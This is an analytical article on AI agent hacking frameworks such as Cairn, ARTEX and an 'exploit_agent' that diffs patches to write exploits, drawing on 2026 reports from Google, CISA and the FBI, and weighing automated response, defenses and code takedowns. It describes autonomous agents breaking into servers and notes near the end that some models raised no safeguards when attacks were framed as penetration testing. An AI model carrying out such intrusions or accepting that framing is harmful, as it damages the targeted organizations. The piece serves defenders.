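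### Google's report of November 16

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is dated November 16. Otto (2026) covered it the same day in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

The number of American victims is less clear. Greig writes that Google had seen Cairn in intrusions at "companies" in the US aerospace sector. One organization is the safer reading, because Otto refers to only one and the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, mentions a single intrusion. Otto mentions Cairn and another framework, PentAGI, together in connection with this organization and others across Asia, while the Jerusalem Post's *Google warns of four AI cyberattack tools after FBI alert on ARTEX* links Cairn to the aerospace intrusion and PentAGI to a campaign in Asia.

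Google considered the frameworks too noisy for most espionage and thought language models' false statements would also deter spies. But four days earlier, Unit 42 had judged with moderate confidence that a Cairn campaign was gathering intelligence for China, and Microsoft later reported that Chinese state-backed groups were using ARTEX. Google may be right about spies who need to stay hidden for years, but those who only want to copy some files and leave may accept the noise.

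Most of the attention went to a system Google called "exploit_agent", which Russian-speaking hackers had built. It compares the code of popular programs before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it, all with no person involved. Its targets included French media and education websites.

This system was more independent than the Cairn agents at the universities in one respect, because their operator supplied the addresses. But a flaw it finds through a patch is not a zero-day, and owners who update quickly are safe. The system is a greater danger to users of programs like MONAI Label, whose corrected source code was public for 34 days before users could install a fixed version.

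### CISA's "numerous" incidents and the FBI's second warning

CISA named Cairn in its November 30 alert, along with ARTEX, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

CISA did not break the incidents down by tool, so they may include many Cairn attacks or none. An "incident" may also be an attempt that failed. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had been breached. Greig added that companies that investigate break-ins had told Reuters they saw 30% to 100% more of them over the past month than a year earlier. That increase covers attacks of every kind.

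Canada's cybersecurity agency contributed to the alert. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) notes similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. On December 1, the FBI's director also promoted Countershift, a six-step program for organizations, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

The FBI's December 5 warning is broader than its first, covering campaigns since at least October against several sectors, including government and law enforcement. In describing the attacks, the FBI names ARTEX and groups the rest as "other SI frameworks", so the warning adds no evidence about Cairn. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an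 executive order. The term doesn't mean that the agents are smarter than people. Skinner also notes that the FBI announced no arrests and did not identify the victims or the attackers.

CISA concluded, much as Unit 42 had, that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not attackers' methods or "the vulnerabilities they target". The MONAI Label zero-day is consistent with that statement if CISA meant types of flaw. But installing updates promptly, which CISA also recommends, could not have protected the university from a zero-day.

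### Automatic responses

Amazon advised companies to automate their response to attacks because AI agents are fast and persistent, according to TECH+. CJ Moses argued that agents can find and exploit a flaw before a security team has reviewed the first alert.

Persistence may be the better reason. Suppose a university's security staff work from nine to five on weekdays, and an attack is equally likely to start at any time of the week. An 11-minute attack has a 76% chance of falling entirely outside working hours. The chance is still 67% for a three-hour attack, and 29% for a 16-hour attack. Slowing the attackers from 11 minutes to three hours would therefore help this university less than having a person or an automated system on duty at night.

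At the university whose server the agents took over, an automatic response would have helped only if some system had recognized one of their steps as an attack.

American agencies differ on whether software or staff should start the response. The FBI wants organizations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, then have staff review the activity. CISA recommends that organizations choose people in advance who may carry out approved and tested steps during an attack. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, interprets this as a call for speed. Authorizing people in advance saves the time staff would spend asking for permission, but it doesn't help if the authorized person is unavailable.

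The main objection to automatic action is that it can do damage when the alarm is false, and false alarms are common because attacks are rare. Suppose a program checks 20,000 logins a day, 2 of them by an attacker. If it catches both but also flags 0.1% of the innocent logins, it raises about 22 alarms a day, about 20 of them false. A system that locked an account after each alarm would lock out about 20 innocent people every day to stop one attacker. If the program flagged only 0.001% of innocent logins, there would be about one false alarm every five days.

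An automatic response therefore needs a trigger that rarely has an innocent cause, such as a login to a decoy account that no employee uses, rather than a single failed password.

Attackers can also set off a response on purpose. Cairn's agents collected the real usernames of about 80 researchers at one university. If the university's servers locked accounts after a few wrong passwords, the agents could have shut those researchers out of their work without breaking in. Blocking the attacker's address would cause less disruption, but the FBI warns against doing even this without checking the address first. Its December warning lists 102 addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Some may since have passed to harmless users, because cloud companies reassign addresses.

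The usual reply is to automate the steps that staff can undo, such as disconnecting a server, and leave the others, such as wiping its disk, to people. Suppose stopping a real takeover saves a laboratory $50,000. If disconnecting the server costs $500 in lost work, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1%. If wiping the disk would destroy $40,000 worth of labeled scans, the chance would have to be above 80%. Wiping also destroys the evidence of how the attacker got in, which CISA wants organizations to preserve.

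This is a good rule for a server like the one that Cairn's agents took over, where a mistaken disconnection would delay some research, but it is less reliable where even a short interruption does harm. If a program disconnects the system that shows scans to surgeons, a hospital can reconnect it within ten minutes, but it can't undo any harm done during an operation in the meantime. Organizations need to decide which machines a program may disconnect, and test the arrangement, before an attack.

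### Which defenses have evidence behind them

The attacks with Cairn support some kinds of advice better than others.

| Measure | Attack that succeeded without it | Attempt that it may have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials | Guessed passwords at a standards body and a semiconductor company | More than 30,000 login attempts at a university |
| A login on research tools | MONAI Label accepted requests from strangers | None documented for a research tool |
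| Less exposure to the internet | The agents reached the MONAI Label server directly | None documented |
| Least privilege | The agents' shell had root rights | Possibly the attack on the open Redis database |
| Alerts on unexpected startup files | The agents planted a file that a new process ran | None documented |

The advice to use strong credentials has the best support, because agents got in where they could guess passwords and failed where they couldn't. The comparison is imperfect because the operators and models may have differed, and the university's servers may not have accepted passwords at all. CISA goes further and recommends multifactor authentication that resists phishing. If an account also requires a physical security key, for instance, guessing the password isn't enough to log in.

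The case for requiring a login on research tools is nearly as strong. Reed notes that every credential attempt in the university campaign failed. If MONAI Label had required a login, the agents might have looked for a flaw in it, but it would still have been another obstacle.

Taking the server off the public internet would have blocked the agents' direct route. It would not have protected other machines at the second university, where the agents were already inside the network and had a tunnel supplied by the operator. Dividing networks into separate parts, as CISA advises, keeps an intruder on one machine from reaching all the others.

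The FBI also tells organizations to list all their applications on the internet, including supplier portals, old services and programs that individual departments created. According to its November alert, ARTEX is good at breaking into these neglected systems. A labeling server that one laboratory set up for itself is the same kind of target.

Least privilege means giving each program only the rights it needs. At the university, it would have done more to limit the damage than to prevent the break-in.

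An alert on new or changed startup files could have exposed the attack after the file was planted but before a training run made the server execute it. But administrators and ordinary updates also change such files, so the alert would be a poor trigger for an automatic shutdown unless the program could recognize approved changes. An attacker can also use the same flaw without a startup file. CISA's advice to watch for unusual outgoing traffic would cover more of these variations. In this attack, the labeling server opened a connection to an unknown computer abroad, which such a server seldom has a reason to do.

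Defenders can also look for the noise that Google described. The FBI says signs of AI agents include very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that have just failed, and immediate use of newly found credentials. Some ARTEX attacks include "artex" in the label that a program uses to identify itself to a website. The label is worth checking because doing so takes almost no effort, but anyone with a copy of the code can change it. The FBI has also seen labels that contain reassuring words such as "authorized".

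No one has tested these measures by repeating the university attack with one of them in place. The table shows which weaknesses the agents used, but it doesn't show what they would have tried if one of those had been blocked.

### What removing the code can achieve

Autumn-27 made the ARTEX repository unavailable on October 8, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Users had already copied it. The FBI found in November that ARTEX was still spreading through forks, archived copies, local versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. Censys counted 1,600 open ARTEX consoles about a month after the removal.

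This shows that people kept using ARTEX after the removal, but the removal may still have had an effect. Some of those consoles may date from before October 8, and there might have been more if the official copy had stayed online. Weekly counts from before and after the removal would help show whether growth slowed.

Removing every copy is close to impossible once there are many. Cairn had 269 forks at the end of June. If each independently had a 98% chance of disappearing after a takedown, the chance that all would disappear would be 0.98^269, or about 0.4%. GitHub could delete many forks together, which would improve the odds for copies on its site, but it can't delete copies on people's laptops.

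If a takedown slows development and attackers keep using an old version, defenders have longer to learn how it behaves. This benefit shrinks if a capable group takes over development, as the paid edition of ARTEX suggests may happen. A takedown also harms legitimate testers, who lose the official source and may download a fork with malicious code added.

Taking Cairn's code down would have achieved more in April, before users had made many copies, but nobody had reported any abuse then.

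Cutting off the language model is a better way to interrupt some attacks, because neither ARTEX nor Cairn works without one. When a company cancels a stolen key, every agent using it stops, whichever copy of either framework the agent came from. The operator then needs another key, which is one reason to guard keys as carefully as passwords. This doesn't work against attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX servers, partly because they are cheap and showed no observable safeguards when an operator described the work as penetration testing.
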